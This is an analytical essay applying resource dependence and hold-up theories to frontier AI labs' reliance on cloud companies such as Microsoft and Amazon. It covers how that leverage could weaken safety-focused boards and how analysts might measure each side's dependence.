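# Resource dependence and hold-up: when an AI lab's reliance on a cloud company weakens its governance

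## Why AI labs depend on cloud companies, and what two theories say about it

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A hyperscaler is a cloud company that runs data centers at the largest scale and rents out their computing power. Lists of hyperscalers vary, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, includes Oracle, Meta and Alibaba. Amazon, Google and Microsoft matter most to the labs because each does much more than rent out computing power.

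Those extra roles can affect who controls a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a body with a public mission the power to choose directors, so that someone could put safety ahead of profit. But those directors also depend on suppliers to keep the models running. If a supplier can make a decision harmful enough to the lab, the board may keep its legal powers and still not use them. Two theories address this kind of leverage: resource dependence, from the sociology of organizations, and hold-up, from the economics of contracts.

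### What the cloud companies supply

The largest item is compute, the chips and data center capacity used to train and run AI models. Building it requires a very large upfront investment, so labs mostly rent it. Compute was Anthropic's biggest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the company's stock market prospectus. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a tracker of signed compute contracts, lists $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including any spending caps, so these figures are closer to maximums than to amounts owed. Among the sellers, Oracle and Microsoft each have about $300 billion in contracts,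 and Amazon has $248 billion. OpenAI publishes no filing like Anthropic's, so its figures are less certain.

Some sellers are not hyperscalers. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX. Dina (2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*) reported in November that TensorWave, a much less familiar company, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD's chips.

Capital is the second resource. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI finished reorganizing in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*). Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and venture capital firms (Fortune, 2026). Some of these stakes are now worth more than the accompanying supply deals. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Amazon values its Anthropic holdings at $238.7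 billion, more than twice the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

Labs also rely on cloud companies for distribution, or access to customers who already buy from the cloud company. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an April analysis by the law firm BCLP, describes how Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products and resell OpenAI's services through Azure, its cloud. Amazon offers Claude to its cloud customers through its Bedrock service. Distribution also separates the hyperscalers from other sellers of compute. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages in data, talent and paths to market that Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave lack. A lab that needs corporate customers as well as chips has fewer suppliers to choose from than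 a lab that needs only chips.

The main outside suppliers in late 2026 are these (the entries for distribution date from April, and both labs also sell directly):

| Resource | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon; TensorWave to follow | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Capital | Microsoft, other investors, employees | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, venture capital firms |
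| Distribution | Microsoft | Amazon |

Microsoft and Amazon sell compute to both labs, which compete with each other. The cloud companies also compete with the labs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warns that they may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. All three are also customers for Anthropic's models.

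### What formal governance is for

Besides its usual work, the board of a lab whose founders worried about the dangers of their own product must be able to refuse something profitable, such as releasing a model on schedule or accepting a deal. At OpenAI, a nonprofit parent called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. A committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety across the group (OpenAI Foundation). At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

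A lab's governance rules determine who may make a decision, but not how much the lab stands to lose by making it. A cloud supplier can affect that loss even if it has no votes.

### Resource dependence

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) is the standard statement of resource dependence theory. An organization survives by getting what it needs from other organizations, and those that control what it needs gain power over what it does. The theory's idea of power came from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 treated power as a property of a relationship between two parties. In their textbook, Scott and Davis explain that a supplier's power over a buyer rises with the importance of what it supplies and falls as the buyer finds alternatives. A firm can therefore be weak toward its suppliers and strong toward its customers, and two firms can each have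 power over the other. A dependent firm can cultivate other suppliers, give a supplier's representative a seat on the board, form an alliance or, most drastically, merge. Closer ties give the firm more stability but less freedom. Anthropic is cultivating alternatives by writing software that spreads its work over four kinds of chip and several clouds.

The evidence for this theory is decent but patchy. Early studies found that mergers and shared directors were more common between industries that traded heavily with each other. But the theory is about organizations, and a pattern among industries may not hold for the firms within them. A 1990 study by Baker, which Scott and Davis summarize, looked at individual American companies and their investment banks as the old exclusive ties were loosening. It found that powerful companies moved away from their main bank and cultivated others, while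 weaker companies had to stay with theirs. If AI labs behave the same way, those that most need a second cloud supplier will have the hardest time getting one.

Critics have also long complained that resource dependence theory is too loose to test. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) reviewed the literature in light of the worry, which it traces to Pfeffer himself, that resource dependence had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The complaint partly applies to AI. Labs do depend on cloud companies, but that fact predicts very little until someone specifies how much they depend on them, for what, and compared with which alternative.

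### Hold-up

Hold-up begins later, after a firm has invested. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, considered investments that are worth much more with one particular partner than with anyone else. Before making such an investment, a firm can shop around, and competition keeps the terms reasonable. Afterward, leaving would destroy much of the investment's value, and the partner can use that to demand a better deal. The most the partner can extract is roughly what the investor would lose by leaving, which economists call the quasi-rent. A long-term contract offers some protection, and so does common ownership, in which one side buys the other and disputes become internal. The standard example is General Motors and Fisher Body, the company that made its car bodies. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as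 Organizational Ownership*, returned to that case and described the earlier paper as an extension of Ronald Coase's work on why firms exist.

The economist Oliver Williamson made the same danger part of a general theory of whether a firm should make something or buy it. He argued that the case for making it grows stronger as the investment becomes more specialized, because no contract can cover every circumstance and a partner can exploit the gaps.

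BCLP points out that once a lab has developed a family of models on one kind of chip, moving the work elsewhere takes significant engineering effort and may hurt performance. A cloud company that knows this can push for better terms.

### Where the theories agree and differ

In both theories, a party is weak because its next best option is bad, and Scott and Davis remark that the Fisher Body story sounds like just what Emerson's theory would predict. The theories differ on motive. Williamson's approach supposes that firms arrange their dealings efficiently, or that competition eventually eliminates the ones that don't. Pfeffer held that organizations often act to gain control or stability, whether or not doing so is profitable. Mergers should help distinguish the two views. On Williamson's view, they should save money, and on Pfeffer's, they should remove a troublesome dependence. Scott and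 Davis note that many acquisitions fail to improve performance and that the buyer's share price often drops on the announcement. This supports Pfeffer's view less than it seems to, because overconfident executives would produce the same pattern.

For labs, the difference in timing probably matters more. In a severe chip shortage, a lab depends on whichever companies have capacity, even if it has never signed a contract or adapted its code to a supplier. Hold-up can arise without a shortage, because a lab could choose among ten willing suppliers, commit to one, and be exposed the following year even though the other nine still want its business. A larger supply of compute would therefore relieve resource dependence but might do little about hold-up.

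An observer would also look for different things under each theory. Resource dependence explains compliance, in which the lab does what its supplier would like, possibly without being asked, because it relies on the supplier too much to risk a falling-out. Hold-up explains a change in price or terms that the supplier asks for and gets. Hold-up is easier to detect because new contracts show up in filings and press releases, while there may be no record of a decision that a board considered and quietly dropped.

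Neither theory was developed with safety boards in mind. Resource dependence theory does discuss boards, but mostly as a place for a company to seat people it depends on, in the hope of winning their support. The sociologist Philip Selznick, who described the practice in 1949, argued that it trades sovereignty for support. Large companies seem to have decided that the trade wasn't worth it. Scott and Davis cite a survey of 786 big American firms, which found that by 1994 no more than 4% of the manufacturers had an executive from a major buyer or supplier on the board. A safety board has nearly the opposite purpose, since it exists to keep certain decisions away from people with money at stake. The hold-up literature is even less applicable. It generally treats a firm as a single bargainer that wants to make money, and a board willing to give up revenue for its mission doesn't fit that description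 well.

### Who has applied them to AI companies

Many writers have described the labs' dependence on cloud companies. Work that uses either theory by name to do so appears to be scarce.

The closest application of hold-up theory concerns a different relationship. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) examines what companies that sell specialized AI products to lawyers, accountants or hospitals risk when they let a general-purpose AI agent take over contact with the customer. An appendix applies Williamson's framework, and later work by Grossman, Hart and Moore on how ownership affects the incentive to invest, to cases where the two sides negotiate a contract. The paper's advice includes avoiding dependence on a single provider of agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have the stronger bargaining position in that setting. The paper also treats compute as a generic input that confers little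 advantage, since anyone can rent it. That is reasonable for a company selling software to accountants, but much less so for a frontier lab. Anthropic's prospectus lists failing to secure enough compute among the significant risks to its business.

Competition lawyers have addressed control more directly. A 2024 post on the Oxford Law Blogs tried to reconstruct why the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft did not have a controlling influence over OpenAI. It suggested that the Commission may have looked at OpenAI's "economic dependence" on Microsoft, then its exclusive cloud provider. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) defends the British regulator's similar finding that the partnership was not a merger, on the ground that Microsoft's influence had gradually declined, but holds that other competition concerns remained. But merger regulators decide whether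 control of a company has passed to someone else, and a board could lose the practical use of an important power, such as holding back a profitable model, without any change that those regulators would recognize. The findings are therefore some evidence against outright control by Microsoft, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's board has lost the practical use of such a power.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) trace these dependencies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 model developers, they used automated searches to gather more than 13,000 public documents and extract the links between about 9,700 organizations. Their first reason for mapping these links is that dependencies create power, an idea close to Emerson's. Organizations that control scarce resources, they add, can set prices and indirectly control risks further down the chain. Such a map shows which organizations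 are connected, but it shows less about how badly either side would suffer if a connection broke, and public documents leave out private deals. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, cites earlier critical work by Whittaker and by Luitse. Luitse argues that the design of corporate clouds itself produces lock-in.

Two of the analyses already mentioned come close to the two theories without adopting them. The AI Now Institute describes the partnerships as moving from exclusivity toward "mutual dependence", a term also used in the resource dependence literature. BCLP concludes that OpenAI has tied itself to its partner mainly through contracts and Anthropic mainly through engineering, with similar results. This is close to a hold-up argument, though BCLP cites neither theory.

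Several sources therefore support the premise that labs depend on cloud companies and that this dependence gives the companies leverage. Comparing how much each side needs the other, identifying the investments a lab could not take elsewhere, and checking its contracts for protection all apply established ideas to a new industry. Neither theory claims that this leverage leads a board to leave its legal powers unused. That inference is original and needs testing against actual disputes between labs and their partners.

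## Measuring which side depends more on the other

Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing power, and OpenAI's payments make up a noticeable part of Microsoft's revenue, so each could hurt the other by walking away. To find out which would suffer more, an analyst has to measure dependence in both directions. Resource dependence theory takes its method for doing so from Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962).

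### Emerson's formula

One party, A, depends on another, B, more when A cares more about what B controls, and less when A can get it somewhere else. The cost of using an alternative counts too. A second cloud supplier that needs a year to build its data centers does little for a lab that is short of capacity today. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. His central claim is that this power equals B's dependence on A. Writing P for power and D for dependence:

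P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The equations are less exact than they look, because Emerson specified only whether each influence raises or lowers dependence and left the question of how the two combine to later research. He also declined to give a standard way of measuring either influence, since he wanted the theory to cover everything from playmates to nations. Anyone who puts numbers on a lab's dependence therefore has to add their own assumptions.

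Power in this sense can spread from one subject to another. Emerson's example is a person drawn into crime by someone they depend on for love and respect. Similarly, a lab that depends on a supplier for chips could face pressure over a product launch or the choice of a chief executive. Power can also exist without being used, and it becomes visible when one side demands something the other doesn't want to give. A lab and its supplier can therefore have friendly relations for years whether the supplier has a great deal of power or almost none.

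Sometimes the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less, a process Emerson called cost reduction. A board might persuade itself that the release schedule its supplier prefers is the right one. The board would still be just as exposed to the next demand, and its compliance would look like agreement to an outsider.

The weaker party can change the balance of power in four ways. It can want the resource less, find other sources, make the stronger party value its contribution more, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with others in the same position. For a lab, these might mean training smaller models, signing with a second cloud company, getting its models into the supplier's products, or bargaining jointly with other labs. Selling the supplier a large stake also makes the supplier value the lab more, because it then has more to lose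 if the lab fails, so the sale may strengthen the lab's position as well as the supplier's.

### What to measure

Pfeffer and Salancik made it easier to find data on Emerson's two influences. They divided a resource's importance into its size, meaning its share of everything the organization buys or sells, and its criticality, meaning how hard it would be for the organization to keep going without it. The two can differ a lot. Electricity is a small part of most offices' costs, yet few offices could work without it.

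They also asked who has discretion over the resource. Jaquette's university lecture, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, again uses electricity as the example. Every organization needs it, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it. A cloud company has more freedom to choose its customers, at least until it signs a contract. The last test is concentration, or how few alternative sources there are.

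Applied to a lab and its cloud supplier, the tests give two sets of questions.

| Test | The lab's dependence on the supplier | The supplier's dependence on the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | What share of the lab's compute, new capital and sales comes through this supplier? | What share of the supplier's revenue comes from this lab? |
| Criticality | How long could the lab serve its customers and train models without it? | Which of the supplier's products would stop working or get worse? |
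| Discretion | Can the supplier delay, cut or redirect the capacity? | Can the lab move its spending or withhold its models? |
| Concentration | How much could the lab get elsewhere, how soon and at what extra cost? | Who else would buy the capacity, and who else could supply the models? |

The answers can change over time. A lab allowed to use only one cloud supplier one year may be allowed to use four the next, and a chip shortage can make those four much less useful.

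### When an organization complies

Even a very dependent organization doesn't do everything its suppliers want. Pfeffer and Salancik listed conditions under which an organization will comply with an outsider's demand:

1. It knows what the outsider wants.
2. It gets some resource from the outsider.
3. That resource is a critical or important part of its operations.
4. The outsider controls the resource, and the organization has no other source.
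5. The organization does not control anything critical to the outsider in return.
6. The outsider can see what the organization does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Complying would not conflict with the demands of others on whom the organization depends.
8. The organization does not control how the outsider decides on or expresses the demand.
9. The organization is able to do what the outsider asks.
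10. It wants to survive.

The third, fourth and fifth conditions repeat Emerson's formula, but some of the others matter more for AI labs than they first appear to. A cloud company can easily see whether a lab released a model on time, but would find it much harder to judge how thoroughly the lab tested it. If the list is right, we would expect labs to give way on release dates sooner than on the quality of testing. The last condition, which most companies trivially meet, may not hold for a board that would rather see its company close than abandon its mission. A threat to cut off supplies would have less effect on such a board.

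The list doesn't weight its conditions or show what happens when six hold and four don't. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, judged the theory well confirmed overall but found this a gap. Pfeffer and Salancik described many ways to respond to pressure, including complying, hiding information and pretending to have complied, but didn't systematically work out when an organization will choose each one. Nienhüser also pointed out that an organization that gives in once can expect more demands, because outsiders treat past success as a sign of future success.

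### Avoiding a circular argument

A critic could object that the whole approach is circular, since it attributes the lab's concession to the supplier's power and then cites the concession as evidence of that power. Emerson's equation makes this mistake easy because it defines power as the resistance that one side can overcome. If an analyst infers who was dependent from who won, no outcome can contradict the equation. As Nienhüser points out, testing a theory that excludes no possible event is pointless.

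The objection is fair against much casual talk about "leverage", but the equation can be tested if the analyst measures its two sides separately, starting with dependence. Before a dispute, the analyst records the answers to the questions in the table, states which side should give way, and says what result would count against the prediction. The equation has failed if a lab with plenty of alternatives gives in immediately, or if a lab with none repeatedly refuses its supplier and suffers nothing.

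The analyst also needs evidence of what the board wanted before the supplier stated its preference, because otherwise the analyst can't tell whether the board yielded or already agreed.

For past disputes, the best substitute is to use only documents written before the outcome. This is a weaker safeguard because the analyst already knows the outcome and may pick documents that fit it.

### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

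Measures of each side's dependence on the other can be combined in two ways. Power imbalance is the difference between the two, and mutual dependence is their sum. Suppose an analyst scores dependence from 0 to 10, and the scores are 2 and 1 in one relationship and 9 and 8 in another. The imbalance is 1 in both cases, but mutual dependence is 3 in the first and 17 in the second. Ending the first relationship would do little harm to either side, while ending the second would severely harm both.

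Pfeffer and Salancik had combined power imbalance and mutual dependence into a single idea, interdependence. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, argued that this was one reason resource dependence theory had been so hard to test.

The two quantities should affect mergers differently. A firm that depends heavily on a partner has a motive to merge with it, since a merger would remove the threat. But Wu et al., discussing the same framework, note that the stronger partner is less willing when the dependence is one-sided. According to Gulati and Sytch (2007), Casciaro and Piskorski argued that high mutual dependence makes the weaker firm better able to overcome the stronger one's resistance.

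Casciaro and Piskorski separated mutual dependence from power imbalance in a study of mergers and acquisitions between industries, using public companies in the United States from 1985 to 2000. They measured mutual dependence as the sum or average of the two sides' dependence, and imbalance as the difference between them or the ratio of the stronger side's power to the weaker side's. Mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers and power imbalance was an obstacle, so a single measure combining them would have mixed opposite effects.

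Measuring the imbalance in dependence as a ratio rather than a difference can change how labs rank. In the scoring example, the difference is the same for both pairs, but the ratio is 2 for the first pair and only about 1.1 for the second. Anyone ranking labs by how far the imbalance favors their suppliers should check that both measures give the same order.

If the finding carries over to AI, a lab that needs its supplier far more than the supplier needs it should tend to stay legally independent but open to pressure. Mergers should be more likely where both sides depend heavily on each other. This complicates Emerson's advice to make the stronger party care more, because a lab that follows it reduces the imbalance but also raises mutual dependence, and so the chance of a merger. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns mergers between industries rather than decisions by boards.

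### How well dependence predicts what firms do

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013), the broadest check on the theory, pooled 157 tests of it (147 in the accepted manuscript, the source of the figures below). It examined whether firms that depend more on others form more ties with them, and whether those ties leave the firms freer to make their own decisions.

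Firms with greater dependence did form more ties, but the effects were small. The average correlation with dependence was 0.17 for shared directors, 0.11 for joint ventures, and 0.08 for alliances and for mergers. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation between firms. Drees and Heugens acknowledge that these effects are small by the usual standards, but point out that other broad theories of organizations, including Williamson's transaction cost theory, do no better. That is a reasonable defense of the theory as an area of research, but dependence still leaves a great deal unexplained for anyone trying to predict what a single lab will do.

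Power imbalance and mutual dependence also had the same average effect, 0.10. Casciaro and Piskorski found that the two worked in opposite directions, but the results may not conflict, because the 0.10 average pools alliances, shared directors and joint ventures with mergers. A dominant firm that refuses to merge with a dependent partner may still be willing to form an alliance with it.

The correlation between ties and autonomy varied by type of tie. Drees and Heugens define autonomy as a firm's freedom to use its own resources without regard to what its partners want. The correlation was 0.19 for alliances, 0.11 for shared directors, 0.06 for mergers and 0.05 for joint ventures. They argue that this is because a firm can leave an alliance more easily than it can undo an ownership deal.

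According to the theory, dependence should reduce a firm's autonomy, but in their correlation table the two are positively correlated, at 0.15 across 203 samples. The measures of autonomy may partly explain this. They include a company's cash on hand, its independence from government and whether professional managers run it instead of its founder, none of which is close to a board's ability to refuse a supplier. The result is therefore weak evidence that dependence is harmless, but this large literature also has not established that dependence weakens a board's ability to refuse a supplier, which is the link that matters most for lab governance.

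### OpenAI and Microsoft in both directions

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is easier to measure, because Microsoft publishes its accounts. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices combined.

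Measuring OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft requires separate estimates for compute, capital and sales. AIStockWire lists about $300 billion in compute contracts for Microsoft and a total of $730.4 billion for OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's contracts are with Anthropic, so Microsoft accounts for at most about 41% of OpenAI's total. Microsoft could supply a larger share of the computing power OpenAI uses today, because some of the newer suppliers have yet to deliver.

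OpenAI depends on Microsoft for capital to the extent that it needs Microsoft's money in future funding rounds, and it can also ask other investors. Microsoft's stake, roughly 27% in October 2025, is a poor measure of this dependence because Microsoft cannot take back money it has already invested. OpenAI publishes no accounts that would show how much of its revenue comes through Microsoft, but the share is well below 100% because OpenAI also sells directly to customers.

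On size alone, OpenAI relies on Microsoft for up to 41% of its contracted compute, and Microsoft relies on OpenAI for 11% of its revenue. The gap is wider on criticality, because OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without computing power, while Microsoft has several other large businesses. Concentration has moved in OpenAI's favor now that Microsoft is no longer its exclusive cloud provider. Discretion depends on the contract, which the two companies rewrote more than once between 2019 and 2026.

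However, the 11% figure is a poor guide to what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI stopped buying. Microsoft would still have the data centers and could rent them to someone else or use them for its own AI products, so it would lose only the revenue it could not replace. Similarly, OpenAI would lose only the compute it could not find elsewhere. The table below applies this to two invented markets. The percentages resold and replaced are assumptions, chosen to show how much the state of the market matters.

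| | Compute is scarce | Compute is plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity Microsoft could resell or reuse | 90% | 30% |
| Microsoft's lost revenue | about 1% of its total | about 8% of its total |
| Microsoft compute OpenAI could replace | 20% | 80% |
| OpenAI's lost compute | up to 33% of its contracted total | up to 8% of its contracted total |

The contracts are identical in both columns. In a shortage, OpenAI would lose up to a third of its contracted compute while Microsoft would barely be affected. In a glut, the two percentages are nearly equal. But one is a percentage of revenue and the other a percentage of compute, so equal percentages don't mean equal harm, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. An analyst could convert both into an estimated loss of company value, but that would require more guesswork.

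Revenue also leaves out some of what Microsoft gets from OpenAI. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, and its stake would lose value if OpenAI got into trouble. Both make Microsoft more dependent than its sales suggest, although it also buys models from Anthropic and so has an alternative. The evidence suggests that OpenAI is still the more dependent of the two. How much more is uncertain, and probably depends more on how scarce compute is than on Microsoft's revenue.

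### Scholars who doubt the leverage

In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Barnett (2026) argues that regulators have exaggerated the power of large technology companies over AI developers. In his view, the partnerships are mostly an efficient division of labor in which the large companies supply money and infrastructure and the developers supply innovation. Developers usually have non-exclusive deals with several of these companies, which compete hard with one another. He also points out that technology leaders can fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone arrived.

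Barnett asks whether a company that dominates one market can use its partnerships to take over another, not whether it can sway a lab's board. But his point about multiple suppliers is relevant to Emerson's formula, because the availability of alternatives is one of the formula's two factors. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Amazon are the kind of evidence he has in mind, and they are a good reason to think that Microsoft has less power over OpenAI than it once did.

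His argument about efficiency is less reassuring, because an efficient arrangement can still leave one side exposed. Cen and colleagues observe that the specialization that makes AI development more efficient can also create interdependence that affects who has power.

Suppliers may also choose not to use all their leverage. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that very unequal power can leave even the stronger side worse off. The stronger side gets a larger share of each deal, but the unfairness makes the two sides deal with each other less, and the damage grows as they become more dependent on each other. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 fit this prediction. A cloud company that wants a lab's business for the next ten years might therefore hold back. It would be less restrained over a single decision that mattered a great deal to it, such as whether to release an important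 model.

Barnett's case is strongest if a lab can shift its work when a supplier becomes difficult. Contracts with four suppliers give little protection if all four have sold everything they can build, or if moving would take a year of engineering. It is more useful to measure how much of its work a lab could move within a few weeks, and what it would lose by moving, than to count its suppliers.

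## Finding the investments that expose a lab to hold-up

How much a lab would lose by changing suppliers depends largely on how much it has already spent adapting to its current one. A good recruiter is useful whichever cloud a lab rents, but months spent tuning software for Amazon's chips may be nearly wasted if the lab moves to a cloud that doesn't offer them. Economists call the second kind of spending a relationship-specific investment.

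### How many possible partners become one

A supplier can demand new terms only after the buyer's investment has turned many possible partners into one. Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". In UBS's profile *Oliver Williamson*, the economist Oliver Hart explains the idea with a coal mine. The mine can't move, but many power companies could build a plant beside it, so at first they compete. Once one of them has built there, it would have to ship coal in from elsewhere if it stopped using the mine, and the other power companies no longer compete.

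The demand for new terms usually follows something the parties didn't foresee. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) supposes that the plant needs pure coal but that nobody could list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, without breaking the contract, and can charge a great deal to supply low-ash coal instead. Hart traces this power to residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A cloud contract would have a similar gap if it specified how much computing power a lab would get but not which customers would get a new generation of chips first.

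Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, argued that most people do what they say most of the time and that most gaps in contracts cause no trouble. He expected trouble when an unusual event raised the stakes between two parties that already depended on each other. An analyst should therefore pay most attention to what happens between a lab and its supplier during a chip shortage, a sudden jump in demand or a quarrel over a model. Years of good relations before such an event are weak evidence that the lab is safe.

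### Measuring what the investor could lose

Klein, Crawford and Alchian give the example of a printing press that its owner has installed for publisher B. A second publisher, C, would also use the press but would pay less.

| | Dollars per day |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed payment from publisher B | 5,500 |
| Cost of running the press | 1,500 |
| Cost of buying the press, spread over its life | 4,000 |
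| What the press would be worth if moved elsewhere | 1,000 |
| Most that publisher C would pay | 3,500 |

At $5,500 the owner just breaks even. The quasi-rent is the payment minus the running cost and the value elsewhere, or 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000. B can take almost $2,000 of this a day by cutting its payment to just above $3,500, because the owner would switch to C only if B offered less than that. The owner would then lose money on the press but still do better by running it than by moving it. If C didn't exist, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

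The purchase price of the press doesn't enter either calculation. Similarly, a lab that has spent a fortune on software has little to fear if the software runs almost as well on another cloud. The analyst needs to know what the software is worth with the present supplier and with the best available alternative. A second cloud company offering the same chips is the equivalent of publisher C, even if the lab never buys anything from it.

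Klein and colleagues also distinguished quasi-rents from monopoly profits. If every cloud company raises its prices because chips are scarce, labs pay more, but nobody has exploited their past investments. A better sign of hold-up would be a supplier charging more to labs that can't easily leave than to new customers who are still choosing. Even then, the supplier may offer an innocent explanation. In the printing example, the publisher might claim that business is bad, and the press owner might invent a breakdown or high maintenance costs, which would be hard to disprove in court.

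### The specific investments in AI

Williamson listed several ways in which an investment can be specific to one partner. Five of them have fairly clear counterparts in AI. (He also included brand names.)

| Kind of specificity | Example in AI | Who is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Code tuned to one family of chips | The lab |
| Human | Engineers trained on those chips | Mostly the lab |
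| Site | A data center and its power supply | Whoever owns the site or must pay for its power |
| Temporal | A training run or service that can't wait | Mostly the lab |
| Dedicated | A data center built for one lab | Mostly the supplier |

Code is probably the easiest of these to study. For *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) spent a couple of weeks trying Amazon's latest AI chips. To train a model on earlier versions, researchers had to add special commands to their code and work with an unfamiliar system. They can now use PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models, in the ordinary way. Chen and Patel liked the result but found some bugs, and judged the software far less mature than Nvidia's.

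Code written for standard software is easier to move to another chip, although engineers would probably still have to redo the final tuning for each one. The difficulty of moving also depends on what the chips are used for. Trainium has long been better at running finished models than at research, because finished models change slowly while researchers keep trying new designs that need a wider range of software. A lab leaving Nvidia's chips for Amazon's could therefore expect more trouble with its research than with serving models to customers. Chen and Patel add that AI coding agents are helping Amazon's team make rapid progress. If agents can also rewrite a lab's code for another chip, older estimates of the cost of switching will be much too high.

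Engineers' skills are harder to measure because they build up gradually. Williamson gives learning by doing as an example of specificity that develops after a contract begins. A lab could have almost no such exposure when it signs and a lot three years later, without any new document recording the change. Buying its own data centers wouldn't necessarily help. Hart observes that a power company gains little by buying a coal mine if the mine's manager is irreplaceable, since the manager can then demand a huge raise.

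A data center is about as hard to move as a coal mine, but it can serve distant customers, so its location ties it more closely to the local power company than to any lab. Labs take on this exposure themselves when they contract for power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic would have to renew or replace the chips several times during such a deal, and each time the chip supplier would know that Anthropic had to pay for the power regardless. The data centers Forlini describes, which Anthropic plans to set up for itself, could increase this exposure while reducing its dependence on cloud companies.

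Timing can expose a lab to hold-up even if the lab has adapted nothing to its supplier. Klein and colleagues noticed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally didn't. A press owner could do serious harm to a newspaper by stopping for a single night, whereas a book publisher has time to find another printer. Running a chatbot resembles printing a newspaper. A training run falls somewhere in between. Engineers save its progress at intervals and can restart it later, but they need many suitable chips to do so, and rivals gain ground in the meantime.

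*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If a supplier pulled out, Anthropic might be able to keep its customers by giving them capacity meant for research, to the extent that its different chips allowed. Its research would then suffer most, probably including its safety research.

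Anthropic's deals with SpaceX carry this sort of risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that either company can end them on 90 days' notice, one from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. At full delivery the two deals are worth about $3.1 billion a month, while Anthropic's longer-term suppliers together average about $3.8 billion a month in the year to September 2027. Much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's arrives later, so SpaceX could do far more damage by leaving in the spring of 2027 than after the new data centers open. But SpaceX would also need another customer for a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic has the same right to leave.

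### When the lab can hold up its supplier

A cloud company that builds for one lab is in the position of the press owner. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. According to Global Data Center Hub, other companies own this capacity and can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay. An owner with loan payments to make can't leave a data center empty for long, so Anthropic could wait until the building was finished and then ask for a discount.

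The lab would also have a believable excuse for not paying in full. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. If they did, Anthropic could truthfully tell its suppliers that it couldn't pay in full. A supplier would struggle to tell a lab in real difficulty from one that was bargaining, and might have to give both the same discount.

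How much the supplier could lose depends on how easily it could rent the capacity to someone else, as it did for Microsoft. Chips that suited few other customers would make that harder, even in a shortage. Lenders appear to worry about this. In June, the newsletter Augment Pulse described a proposed deal of about $36 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with the chip company Broadcom supporting their resale value for the safest classes of debt. Nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. If the description is right, the lenders wanted protection in case the chips were worth less to other customers than to Anthropic.

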